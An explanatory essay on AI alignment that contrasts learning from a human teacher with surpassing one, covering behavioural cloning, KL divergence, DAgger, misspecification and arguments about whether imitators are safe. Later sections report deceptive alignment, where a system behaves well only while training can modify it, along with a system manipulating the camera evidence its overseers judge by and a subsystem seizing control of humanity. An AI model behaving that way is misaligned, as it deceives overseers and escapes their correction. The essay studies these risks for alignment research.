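# Learning from a Human Teacher and Learning to Surpass One in AI Alignment

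## What it means to learn from a teacher or to surpass one

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Engineers choose a measure of success for a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the system, often billions of them, until it scores well. Very often the measure comes from a record of what a person did in a situation, or from a person's verdict on what the system did. That person is the teacher, and the system in training is the learner. A group of people or another AI model can also be the teacher.

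Learning from people keeps a system close to human behaviour, which is reassuring. It also tends to keep the system near human ability, which for many purposes defeats the point of building it. The central question is whether a system can be better than its teacher at a task and still do what the teacher wants.

### One task, three ways to train

Suppose a woman wants an AI system to answer her email. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible reply to each message, and training changes this policy. To guide those changes, the training procedure needs a training objective, a single quantity to increase or decrease. In many methods, designers build the objective from a reward, which is a number assigned to a reply or its consequences.

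She could have the system copy her. Its developers collect ten thousand of her old replies and adjust the policy to make those replies more probable, given the messages that prompted them. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. It needs no reward, and nobody has to say what makes a reply good. The policy learns her tact and also her habit of forgetting attachments. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on early methods for training AI from human feedback, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, "If the humans make bad predictions, we get bad predictions."

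Or the developers could try to infer her preference. They could show her pairs of draft replies, ask which she would rather send, fit a reward model that predicts her answers, and then train the policy to score well on that model. Alternatively, they could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from her old mail what she seems to have wanted. The preference can be mundane. In the 2020 survey talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah counts a robot that learns how its owner wants a room cleaned as "value learning".

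The remaining option is to reward the result. The developers write a test, such as whether the recipient answered within a day, let the system try many replies, and reinforce the ones that pass, regardless of what she thinks of the wording. The system may find phrasings that work better than hers, but it may also learn that false urgency gets quick answers.

How much the last two methods differ depends on how long a person waits before judging the system's work. On AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a system that drafts emails to a user's friend. The user can judge an email as soon as it is drafted, after seeing the friend's response, or three years later, when she can ask how much the system's decisions contributed to a lasting friendship. When the email is drafted, a system that has sent a hundred billion emails may predict far better than she can whether it will get a response. Waiting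 lets her judge better because she can see how the friend reacted, but it also gives the system more opportunity to manipulate the evidence she will use.

### Measuring how far a learner departs from its teacher

The usual measure of how far one policy departs from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is

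D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under P than under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when P and Q are swapped.

Suppose the teacher accepts half of her invitations, while the learner accepts 99 in 100. With the teacher first, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61. With the learner first, it is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. If the learner never declines, the teacher-first divergence becomes infinite, while the learner-first divergence rises only to ln 2, about 0.69.

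The teacher-first order therefore heavily penalises a learner for leaving out something the teacher does, while the learner-first order does so for adding something the teacher never would, such as accepting an invitation and then sending the host a bill. Behavioural cloning in effect minimises the teacher-first version. Designers who want to keep a learner close to a trusted policy during trial-and-error training usually penalise the learner-first version. Neither order distinguishes improvements from faults, so a learner that remembers the attachments its teacher forgets also counts as departing from the teacher.

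### Outer alignment, inner alignment and Christiano's division

Outer alignment, which Shah calls the specification problem, is the problem of choosing a training objective whose optimum is what the designers want. Standard practice assumes that the designers have an infallible description of the best behaviour in every situation, but they never do.

Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on. Shah explains it with a search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The search first finds programs with useful habits, such as opening in the centre square. Later it finds a program that itself searches through possible moves for the best one. That program wins or draws at tic-tac-toe, so its goal looks right. But in Connect Four, where a player needs four in a row, it may keep looking for three and lose badly. The email assistant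 could fail in the same way. If every draft the teacher approved during training happened to be short, the trained policy might pursue brevity, and nobody would notice until a message needed a long answer.

Christiano is unsure how useful the distinction between outer and inner alignment is. On AXRP he guessed that the techniques that end up working will not divide neatly into outer and inner ones. He most often distinguishes settings by whether a single decision can do serious damage. If no single decision can, as with most email, developers can keep retraining the system on its own mistakes, and a good reward is enough. Otherwise, a system that performs well on average could still do serious damage. He prefers this distinction because an assumption about the environment leaves the rest of the problem visible, whereas assuming that the system will internalise its objective can hide most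 of the difficulty.

He nevertheless used the outer and inner split to organise the field in a talk at the 2019 EA Global conference, published as Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*. The talk is about intent alignment, meaning that an AI system is trying to do what people want it to do, whether or not it is competent enough to succeed. Under outer alignment Christiano separates learning from a teacher from going beyond one. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment*, a later post that redraws the diagram from the talk, places these methods on the two branches:

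- Learning from a teacher: imitate the behaviour the teacher demonstrates; learn behaviour that the teacher rates highly; or infer the preferences the teacher seems to be satisfying, and optimise for those.
- Going beyond a teacher: extrapolate from cases the teacher understands to cases the teacher does not; infer the teacher's real preferences robustly enough to optimise them hard; or build a better teacher, for example by having AI systems help a person break a question into parts, or by having them argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

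The diagram's two branches, learning from a teacher and surpassing one, correspond roughly to the easy and the hard part of outer alignment. Preference inference appears on both, but surpassing the teacher demands more of it. A system that treats everything the teacher does as an expression of what she wants will reproduce her behavior, including mistakes such as forgotten attachments. To outperform her, it has to infer which of her actions were errors. Rewards from an automatic check, such as a win in a board game, have no separate place on either branch, presumably because the diagram is about tasks whose goal nobody has managed to write down.

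Two branches may also be too few, since people can judge many tasks they cannot do. Christiano's 2021 account is clearer because it focuses on whether the teacher can say which of two attempts is better. If she can, he thought it plausible, though he was not confident, that the remaining problems are mostly about how much human time the training takes. The harder cases are those where she hopes the AI will help her find out which attempt is better.

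Whatever the method, making an AI system safe may take extra resources or reduce its ability. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry defines that term as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. If the email assistant needs five thousand of the teacher's ratings before it works as well as a rival that aims only for quick answers, those ratings are part of the tax. The tax also includes any ability lost because she refuses to send replies whose reasoning she cannot follow. Christiano distinguishes two responses. People can find ways to pay the tax, by persuading developers to bear it or by coordinating so that they all do. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easy to align or by making existing ones easier to align. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the short post that presented the talk, Rohin Shah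 noted that the diagram applies the tax only to alignment, not to competence. That fits the incentives, since developers will invest in competence anyway. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raises the same concern in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, where he judges proposals for advanced AI by their outer and inner alignment and by whether they are competitive in training and performance.

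### What counts as outperforming the teacher

People say that an AI system "outperforms humans" about very different achievements, and the alignment problem changes with the achievement.

The assistant might write replies no better than the teacher's, only faster and for almost no money. Shah describes an extreme version, a system that approximates in a few minutes what a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought, and says it would presumably count as superintelligent. But nobody reads every reply from a system that writes a million a day, so it can look excellent on average even if it very occasionally does something disastrous. Christiano's extreme case on AXRP is a system that behaves well except that in one of every quadrillion decisions it starts trying to kill everyone.

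Surpassing a teacher in reliability means doing every day what she would do on a good day, and somebody has to define a good day. If she never answers emails from one particular cousin, that could be an oversight or a grudge, and her sent mail looks the same either way. The *AI alignment 2018-19 review* states that to do better than the process that generated its data, a system must understand how that process makes mistakes. Christiano thinks that no data cleanly separates a person's limitations from their values, so telling them apart depends on the designers' assumptions. As of 2021, he did not think any good assumptions were available.

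A learner with many teachers can surpass each of them by learning different skills from each, such as negotiating from one and offering condolences from another. But the teachers disagree about some things, such as white lies, so the learner may end up following a standard that none of them holds. No single teacher is expert enough to check everything it learns. Christiano sees a research opportunity in this last difficulty. People who lack some expertise could train a system on questions that require it, and experts could then grade the answers. This would simulate the situation in which no human expert exists, except that experts could still check the results.

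A system may go further and produce results that no human could have. The standard example is move 37 in the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked crazy, and by Shah's account no human would have made it, but it proved crucial to AlphaGo's success. A teacher scoring moves one at a time would presumably have marked it down. AlphaGo could find it because its training reward depended only on who won, which in Go is a perfect specification of the goal. Proof checkers do a similar job for the mathematics that AI systems now produce. Email has no equivalent. Quick answers, bookings and thank-you notes only partly measure what the teacher cares about, and a strong search will find replies that score well on these measures, including ones she would be ashamed of. Her own judgement can still help if she is better at recognising good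 outcomes than at producing them. The *AI alignment 2018-19 review* thread treats this as plausible, and it would let a system trained on her evaluations outperform her.

The teacher's judgement also fails eventually. On AXRP, Christiano gives the example of an infrastructure bill. A person can hardly tell which of two drafts is better, and a thousand people reading together might not do much better. He divides the task into an optimisation problem and a prediction problem. Using more computation easily pushes optimisation past human level, but it is unclear how to get past human level at predicting which law would do good. One workaround is to have the system predict a video of the future under each option and let people pick the future they like. The system then has an incentive to arrange what the camera sees. Christiano imagines a terrible world with a nice little village built in front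 of the camera, and expects that failures of outer alignment would ultimately look something like this.

He considered it a big open question how soon anyone would need AI for such tasks. He thought AI might transform the world before it regularly did things that people could not understand. He also thought that AI's help would be hardest to evaluate on the decisions where society most needs it, such as how to manage the risks of new technologies.

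## Copying what the teacher does

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into a prediction problem. The developers start with demonstrations, which are records of the teacher doing a task from beginning to end. They split each demonstration into pairs of a state, which is everything the learner can see at that moment, and the action the teacher took there. For the email assistant, the state is the incoming message plus the reply so far, and the action is the next word.

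The learner's policy π gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Training searches for the policy with the smallest log loss,

L(π) = − Σ ln π(a|s),

where the sum runs over every recorded pair. A term is small if the policy gave a high probability to what the teacher did, and infinite if the policy ruled it out. In practice the training procedure takes a batch of pairs, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the policy's parameters, shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

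Suppose the old mail contains 100 invitations that look alike, and the teacher accepted 50 of them. A policy that accepts with probability q has a loss of −50 ln q − 50 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.5. The cloned assistant will therefore accept half of such invitations at random, even if the teacher had good reasons that don't appear in the messages. With unlimited data, the log loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the teacher-first KL divergence.

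Base language models learn the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. The people who wrote the text are the teachers, and each action is a token (a word or part of one).

### How small errors compound

The learner trains only on states that the teacher reached, but in use its own actions determine which states it reaches, so a mistake can lead it to states it never saw in training. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

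The argument is short. Take a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a learner that departs from the teacher on a fraction ε of the steps as long as it stays in the teacher's states. Until its first departure it does stay there, so the chances of a first departure at step 1, step 2 and so on add up to at most Tε. After that it may be somewhere no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives

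J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost.

If ε is 0.001 and the learner never recovers from a mistake, it loses on average about 5 steps in a 100-step task and 368 in a 1,000-step task. Making the task ten times longer makes the loss about 75 times larger. A learner that recovered at once would lose an average of 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 1 step in the longer one.

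More demonstrations may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cloned a human player of Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The clone kept falling off, and extra laps from the human made no difference because they were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its clone often got stuck against obstacles, a position the planner had never been in.

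Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Clone the teacher from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

With one lap of driving per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. With an earlier method, which mixed a new policy into the old ones at each round, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Mario, DAgger's learner travelled an average of 2,980 units in stages about 4,250 units long. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the planner took some of the steps in the early rounds, probably because the planner freed Mario from obstacles, which made the data more varied.

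The guarantee behind DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. The argument compares runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the teacher acts for the rest, from t = 0, where the teacher takes every step, to t = T, where the learner does. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner picks a different action from the teacher at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up all T moves gives an extra cost of at most uTε, where ε is now measured on the states the learner visits.

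So DAgger depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the teacher can get the kart back to the middle of the track within a few steps, u is a small constant. If nothing can undo the mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. For example, an assistant that has sent a confidential email to the wrong person could learn from DAgger how its teacher would apologise, but the apology wouldn't undo the disclosure. The teacher also has to stay available to show what she would do in situations she would never have got into.

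Developers of language models now use a similar method, on-policy distillation, in which the teacher is a stronger model. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes the common version. The learner generates its own text, and the reward for each token is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the learner's. Averaged over the learner's own tokens, this reward is the negative of the learner-first KL divergence, whereas ordinary cloning uses the teacher-first KL divergence.

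Compounding error does not explain all the remaining failures, because the teacher evidently knows how to act even in states where its scores are usually assumed to be noise. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) reports a test with AI agents in which the teacher took over from states late in the untrained learner's runs, where the two disagreed most. The teacher still finished tasks, and in every environment it did better than the learner had from the same states.

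### What the choice of log loss changes

The quadratic bound made plain cloning look hopeless for long tasks. Dylan Foster and colleagues reopened the question in 2024 with a result that Rohatgi and colleagues restate and extend. Summing the logarithms of the policy's probabilities at each step gives the logarithm of their product, which is the policy's contribution to the probability of the whole demonstration. Minimising the log loss therefore fits the distribution of trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions.

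That lets statisticians' standard results for fitting distributions apply. Suppose the teacher's policy is one of a finite set Π of policies that the learner could adopt, and the learner sees n demonstrations. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D_H² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here D_H is the Hellinger distance between P and Q, the learner's and the teacher's distributions over trajectories. Its square is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible trajectories, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. If the reward for the whole task lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected reward is at most D_H below the teacher's. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.061, regardless of the number of steps in the task.

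Both results are correct. Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per step and assume the worst about everything else, while Foster's analysis starts from a number of complete demonstrations and a particular loss function. If the learner can lose up to 1 unit of reward at each step, Foster's bound must grow with T because a longer task puts more reward at stake, but it does not grow with T².

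The result requires a discrete set of actions, such as words. A robot arm chooses forces and angles from a continuous range, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that a learner in that setting cannot feasibly match the teacher in the distances that the analysis uses. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. For a policy that uses only the current state, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) puts the worst-case factor at 2^H for a task of H steps. Committing to k actions at a time, which is common in robotics, lowers it to roughly (k+1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰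 to 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still very large. A policy that acts on old observations gets the same reduction.

### The imitation ceiling

All of these guarantees limit how far the learner falls short of the teacher. None of them promises that it will do better. Write V for the expected reward over a whole task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For tasks such as writing, where the state contains everything done so far, Rohatgi and colleagues use the identity

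max over all rewards of [V(teacher) − V(learner)] = D_TV.

D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two policies give each trajectory. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never produce the same trajectory. The maximum covers every possible reward because a cloned learner is trained without one.

The same distance also limits how much the learner can outperform the teacher. If it led by more than D_TV on some reward r, it would trail by more than D_TV on the reward 1 − r, which would contradict the identity. A learner within 0.02 of the teacher can therefore beat her by at most 0.02 on any reward, and a perfect imitator gets exactly her score. Collecting more of her mail only brings the assistant closer to her own rate of forgotten attachments. An imperfect copy can do better than the teacher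 by failing to imitate her mistakes, for instance if the learner is too simple to pick up her forgetfulness, and some methods arrange such departures on purpose.

The learner may also not need to copy the teacher's whole distribution of behaviour. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach and wording, and the learner needs only one. The usual theory assumes that the teacher's policy belongs to a manageable set, which means modelling how particular people write. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a manageable set R, and lets the teacher choose among the correct answers however she likes.

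Minimising the log loss can fail under this assumption. Suppose there are two candidate rules for a set of yes-or-no questions: either only "no" is correct, or both answers are. The first rule is true, so every demonstration is a "no". The second rule allows a policy that answers "no" to every question in the training data and "yes" to every new one, and this policy has the lowest possible log loss. A learner that compared the two rules would make no mistakes, because "no" is correct under both.

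Joshi and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight of 1. It answers each question with the answer that has the most support, meaning the largest total weight of rules that accept it. It then receives the teacher's answer, but no feedback on whether its own was right. It deletes the rules that reject the teacher's answer and doubles the weight of those that accept her answer but reject its own. The total weight never rises, because the algorithm's answer had at least as much support as the teacher's. But each wrong answer doubles the weight of the true rule. After M mistakes that rule weighs 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rules, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the surviving rules can make hundreds of thousands.

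This separates doing as well as the teacher from behaving like her. If every answer is correct, the learner can score perfectly without any demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations would let it reproduce her habits across infinitely many questions. The guarantee is still relative to the teacher. When she is imperfect, the algorithm comes close to her score. It can score higher, but nothing makes it do so. The result also covers only how much data the algorithm needs, not how much computation. The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate rule, which no computer could do if the candidates were all the possible settings of a large neural network.

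### When the closest copy is useless

Often the learner cannot become a copy of the teacher, however much data it has, though the discussion so far has assumed it could. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. The copycat is attractive because it should never do anything the user wouldn't. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that advanced imitators would threaten humanity with extinction. Christiano objects that a machine whose abilities differ from a person's cannot copy the person exactly, and that its closest approximation may be worthless.

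His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks only by taking 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Three candidate policies for the robot compare with the person as follows:

| Robot's policy | KL divergence, robot first | Total variation distance | Squared Hellinger distance |
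|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | ln 20, about 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | infinite | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 1 | 2 |

The person never stacks slowly, so the robot-first divergence is infinite for any robot that ever succeeds slowly. For a robot that always fails, it is only ln(1/0.05), because the person sometimes fails. The robot that always fails is also the closest to the person in Hellinger distance. In total variation distance, it ties with the robot that succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot that never fails is still the farthest from the person.

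Behavioural cloning uses the teacher-first order, which is infinite for all three because none of them ever stacks the blocks in 3 seconds. Engineers might avoid the infinity by giving every outcome a tiny minimum probability. Training then only has to divide the remaining probability between failing and stacking slowly, and it assigns all of it to failing because the demonstrations contain failures but no slow successes.

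The person wants the robot to do something the person never does. Christiano saw no easy and principled way to fix imitation in this case. He thought the sensible response was to fall back on maximising either the outcome or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour.

Theorists call this situation misspecification: the teacher's policy is not among those the learner can adopt. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one available. They look for guarantees of the form

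D_H²(learner, teacher) ≤ C × (the smallest D_H² any available policy achieves) + sampling error.

For the log loss, C can be infinite if the available policies rule out things the teacher does, as the robot's policies rule out fast stacking. Even if they rule nothing out, C grows in proportion to the length of the task. No other objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this growth in general, although the proof uses a contrived example in which the best available policy is already extremely close to the teacher. A method that compares whole trajectories keeps C constant, but it takes an impractical amount of computing. For one simple class of language models, no efficient algorithm can match this method, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

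The block-stacking robot would still fail even if C were 1. The available policy with the smallest Hellinger distance is the one that always fails, so a better algorithm would only find that policy more reliably.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives more everyday examples. A self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. A humanoid robot might be able to complete a backflip from the halfway point but unable to reach that point. More data and computing do not remove these errors. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that because the learner must make some mistakes, it has to try things out to discover which ones have serious consequences.

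Their method alternates between finding the reward that best separates the teacher's behaviour from the learner's and training the learner on that reward. Starting practice runs only from states in the teacher's demonstrations can waste effort on states the learner will never reach. In their control and locomotion experiments, results improved when they added starting states from other data that better matched what the learner could do. The method also lets designers restrict which rewards count, which the log loss alone does not. If every allowed reward depends only on whether the tower stands, slow stacking is as good as fast.

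### Meeting halfway

The teacher can also change what she demonstrates. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes Christiano's version of this, a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that sees their work and guesses whose it is. Eva scores when she guesses right, and Arthur scores when she mistakes him for Hugh. Hugh must do the task every time, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's.

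In the block-stacking case, Hugh begins by stacking in 3 seconds, and Eva easily recognises him. So he slows down to 10 seconds, which Arthur can copy. Always failing was Arthur's closest imitation before, but it now loses, because Hugh never knocks the blocks over in this game and Eva can immediately identify Arthur when it does. The set-up borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them, except that here Hugh, who provides the genuine examples, cooperates with Arthur, which imitates them.

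The procedure never trains Arthur on the consequences of its actions. Only Hugh works out how to get the task done, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If Eva can recognise an action as catastrophic, it will attribute the action to Arthur, because Hugh is very unlikely to take such an action, and Arthur will lose the round.

The drawback is that Arthur can learn only what lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, which is narrower than the set of tasks both can do. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way of moving. Suppose Arthur never learns some task. Hugh always succeeds at it, and Eva can by assumption tell success from failure, so Eva can tell the two players apart. Eva then attributes some ways of doing the task to Hugh and the others to Arthur, and neither player can find a way that Eva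 attributes to the other. So the game fails when Hugh and Arthur share no method that would leave Eva unable to tell them apart.

It is also demanding for Hugh, who has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them. Christiano suggests saving Hugh's time by having the finished system normally act without him. Occasionally the system would pause for Hugh to choose an action before seeing Arthur's, and Eva would guess which action was whose. Not knowing which decisions will be checked, Arthur has reason to act as if any of them might be.

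Developers who train small language models on the output of large ones face a milder form of the same mismatch, because they can pick a weaker teacher, whereas Hugh has to act like one. A very capable teacher may write solutions too long or complex for the learner to absorb, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing a teacher to suit the learner's current ability.

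Meeting halfway makes a useful copy possible by setting a lower limit on Arthur's performance than cloning does. Arthur cannot exceed Hugh or use any skill that Hugh lacks. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would have revealed that the player was a machine. Christiano would need a further procedure to get Arthur from the abilities it shares with Hugh back to its full abilities, and he was unsure how often that would work.

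## Whether a machine that imitates humans is safe

A faithful copy of a person has the person's faults, but it should not have worse ones. Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human and easy to distinguish from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who expects an advanced imitator to cause extinction needs to explain carefully how training could fail so badly.

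The argument covers only systems trained entirely by imitation, and even these may lie, bully people or help a fraudster, since humans do all of these things. Cohen and Hutter think that agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods are dangerous, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. Developers train most current language models both ways, first to predict human text and then with reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that penalising such a system for moving away from the original predictor is not a reliable safeguard.

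### Unable or unwilling

In the EA Forum's discussion of Cohen and Hutter, a commenter named Matthew objected that nobody in history has had the power to subjugate everyone else, so the fact that nobody has done it doesn't show what a person with that power would do. Matthew also expects imitators to be safe, but only because imitation seems unlikely to make them very powerful, and thinks weakness is a poor safeguard in the long run.

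Another commenter replied that people rarely want that much power. In the commenter's view, someone with $10 million has little reason to gamble for $10 trillion, and a good imitator would also stick with index funds. Matthew answered that many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and that he would be surprised if the share were below 10%.

Matthew is right about the history. The claim that few humans would choose extinction is more plausible, and Matthew is also fairly confident of it, though nobody has observed a person with that much power. So the argument is stronger against extinction than against tyranny, and the risk of tyranny depends on how powerful an imitator can become.

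### Predicting a person and being one

Imitation need not keep a system weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text takes more ability than writing it. He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a system that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the factors, which is far harder. A news report is likewise easier to write after the event than to predict before it.

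Yudkowsky's phrasing, that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", annoyed some readers. One pointed out that being a human has no top score either, since a more intelligent person does it better. In the comments Yudkowsky endorsed a weaker reading, that it is possible to keep improving at prediction beyond human level, as it is at chess or computing digits of pi. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how far any particular system will get. Yudkowsky also concludes that it would be surprising if such systems thought as humans do. The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a reason to doubt this. Prediction describes how the system learned, and in the same sense human brains predict what the senses will deliver next.

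A powerful predictor can still produce unimpressive output. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who works out which mistakes a person would make and then acts them out, though she is less error-prone than the person she plays. This supports Cohen and Hutter's argument, which concerns what the system does rather than what it is capable of doing.

However, a system that matches human records exactly can still do things no human could do in its position. If the records include a list of products, each followed by its prime factors, a perfect predictor given a product will supply the factors. Few humans could work them out from the product alone, and the list's author could not either.

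### Whether part of the system could take over

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous. In most of them, the danger is that part of the system acquires a goal and takes over the system's behaviour to pursue it.

The oldest comes from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which is about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Yudkowsky argues that even an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what information to gather and which methods to try. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators:

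1. Imitating a person means predicting what the person would do.
2. Very good prediction requires choices about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Some part of the system makes those choices with the goal of an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to reach with control over humanity and its resources.
5. That part will recognise this and take control.

They reject the last two steps. Accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and world domination would be a strangely indirect way to achieve it. More importantly, the attention-directing part needs some belief about what its choices affect. In all its experience, those choices have affected only a computation that ends when the prediction is produced. The belief that they affect nothing else fits that experience perfectly and is simpler than the alternative, so training should favour it.

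One objection is that a system must understand Earth to predict humans, and Earth contains the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that a description of Earth includes only the choice the system actually makes. To compare options, the system would also have to represent how each alternative would change that computer and then the world, which requires extra machinery that has never improved a prediction. The strength of this reply depends on how much extra machinery is needed, and a system trained on thousands of pages about how AI systems work may not need much.

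#### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that behaves well only while training can still change it. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the program it has learned aims for corner B. The robot makes five runs, and training can change it after each of the first two but not after that. If the robot heads for B on the first run, training changes its aim and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its aim and can go to B on the other three.

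For this to happen, the system must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It must know roughly what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

The examples in Hubinger and colleagues' paper involve reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter complain that people cite the paper as if it had examined imitators. In a similar example with an imitator, one part of the network would predict what a human would do. Another part, with its own goal, would output those predictions until training ended.

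The dispute depends mostly on whether the system would have a goal that outlasts an update. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear when training would favour such a goal. Their most plausible case is a task in which actions have lasting consequences from one episode to the next. When a system trains on a fixed record of human behaviour, its outputs don't affect the next example, which supports Cohen and Hutter's side. A system could more easily gain knowledge of the training process. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system forecasting technology shares might learn about its own situation from data on AI, and a language model is trained on much more text about AI than such a system would be.

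If such a goal arose anyway, Hubinger and colleagues think it could last, because training would do little to change the goal of a system that always behaves well in training. Cohen and Hutter expect training to gradually remove the goal. During training, the scheming part of the system is useful only for approving the prediction, and a fixed "yes" would do that equally well. Training can therefore change that part's parameters to improve predictions. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then gradually loses its ability to identify music once the training data contains only pictures.

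Cohen and Hutter admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on how engineers build the network. Some designs reuse parameters for several jobs, so the scheming part and the predicting part could overlap. Neither paper tests how quickly training removes machinery that does no harm.

#### A planner that looks too far ahead

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes a risk that does not depend on deception. A flexible system that prefers simple explanations and learns to copy human decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, including planning. Because it will not learn that process exactly, it may end up with a planner that has different aims from the human's and seeks power to achieve them. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, and the system might learn to plan in the same way but without the limit.

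Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator trained on human actions would not learn to plan optimally. The objection they address is that "achieve X as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the imitator would adopt it wherever it fits the data. They reply that it doesn't fit, because even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like optimal planning. Nobody has ever taken over the world just to make sure of finishing a task. If some recorded actions did happen to be optimal, the system would need one rule for those and another for everything else, which is more complex than a single rule that people act as humans do.

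This deals with the perfect optimiser, but Krueger's argument needs only an imperfect planner. The disputed premise is that the inevitable error could be dangerous. A planner without a time limit would usually be detectable, because it would make sacrifices for distant benefits that the person ignores. But where long and short planning horizons lead to the same action, it is impossible to tell from the records which one produced it. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and allowed that errors in imitating a human might be fairly harmless.

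#### Plans, stories and demons

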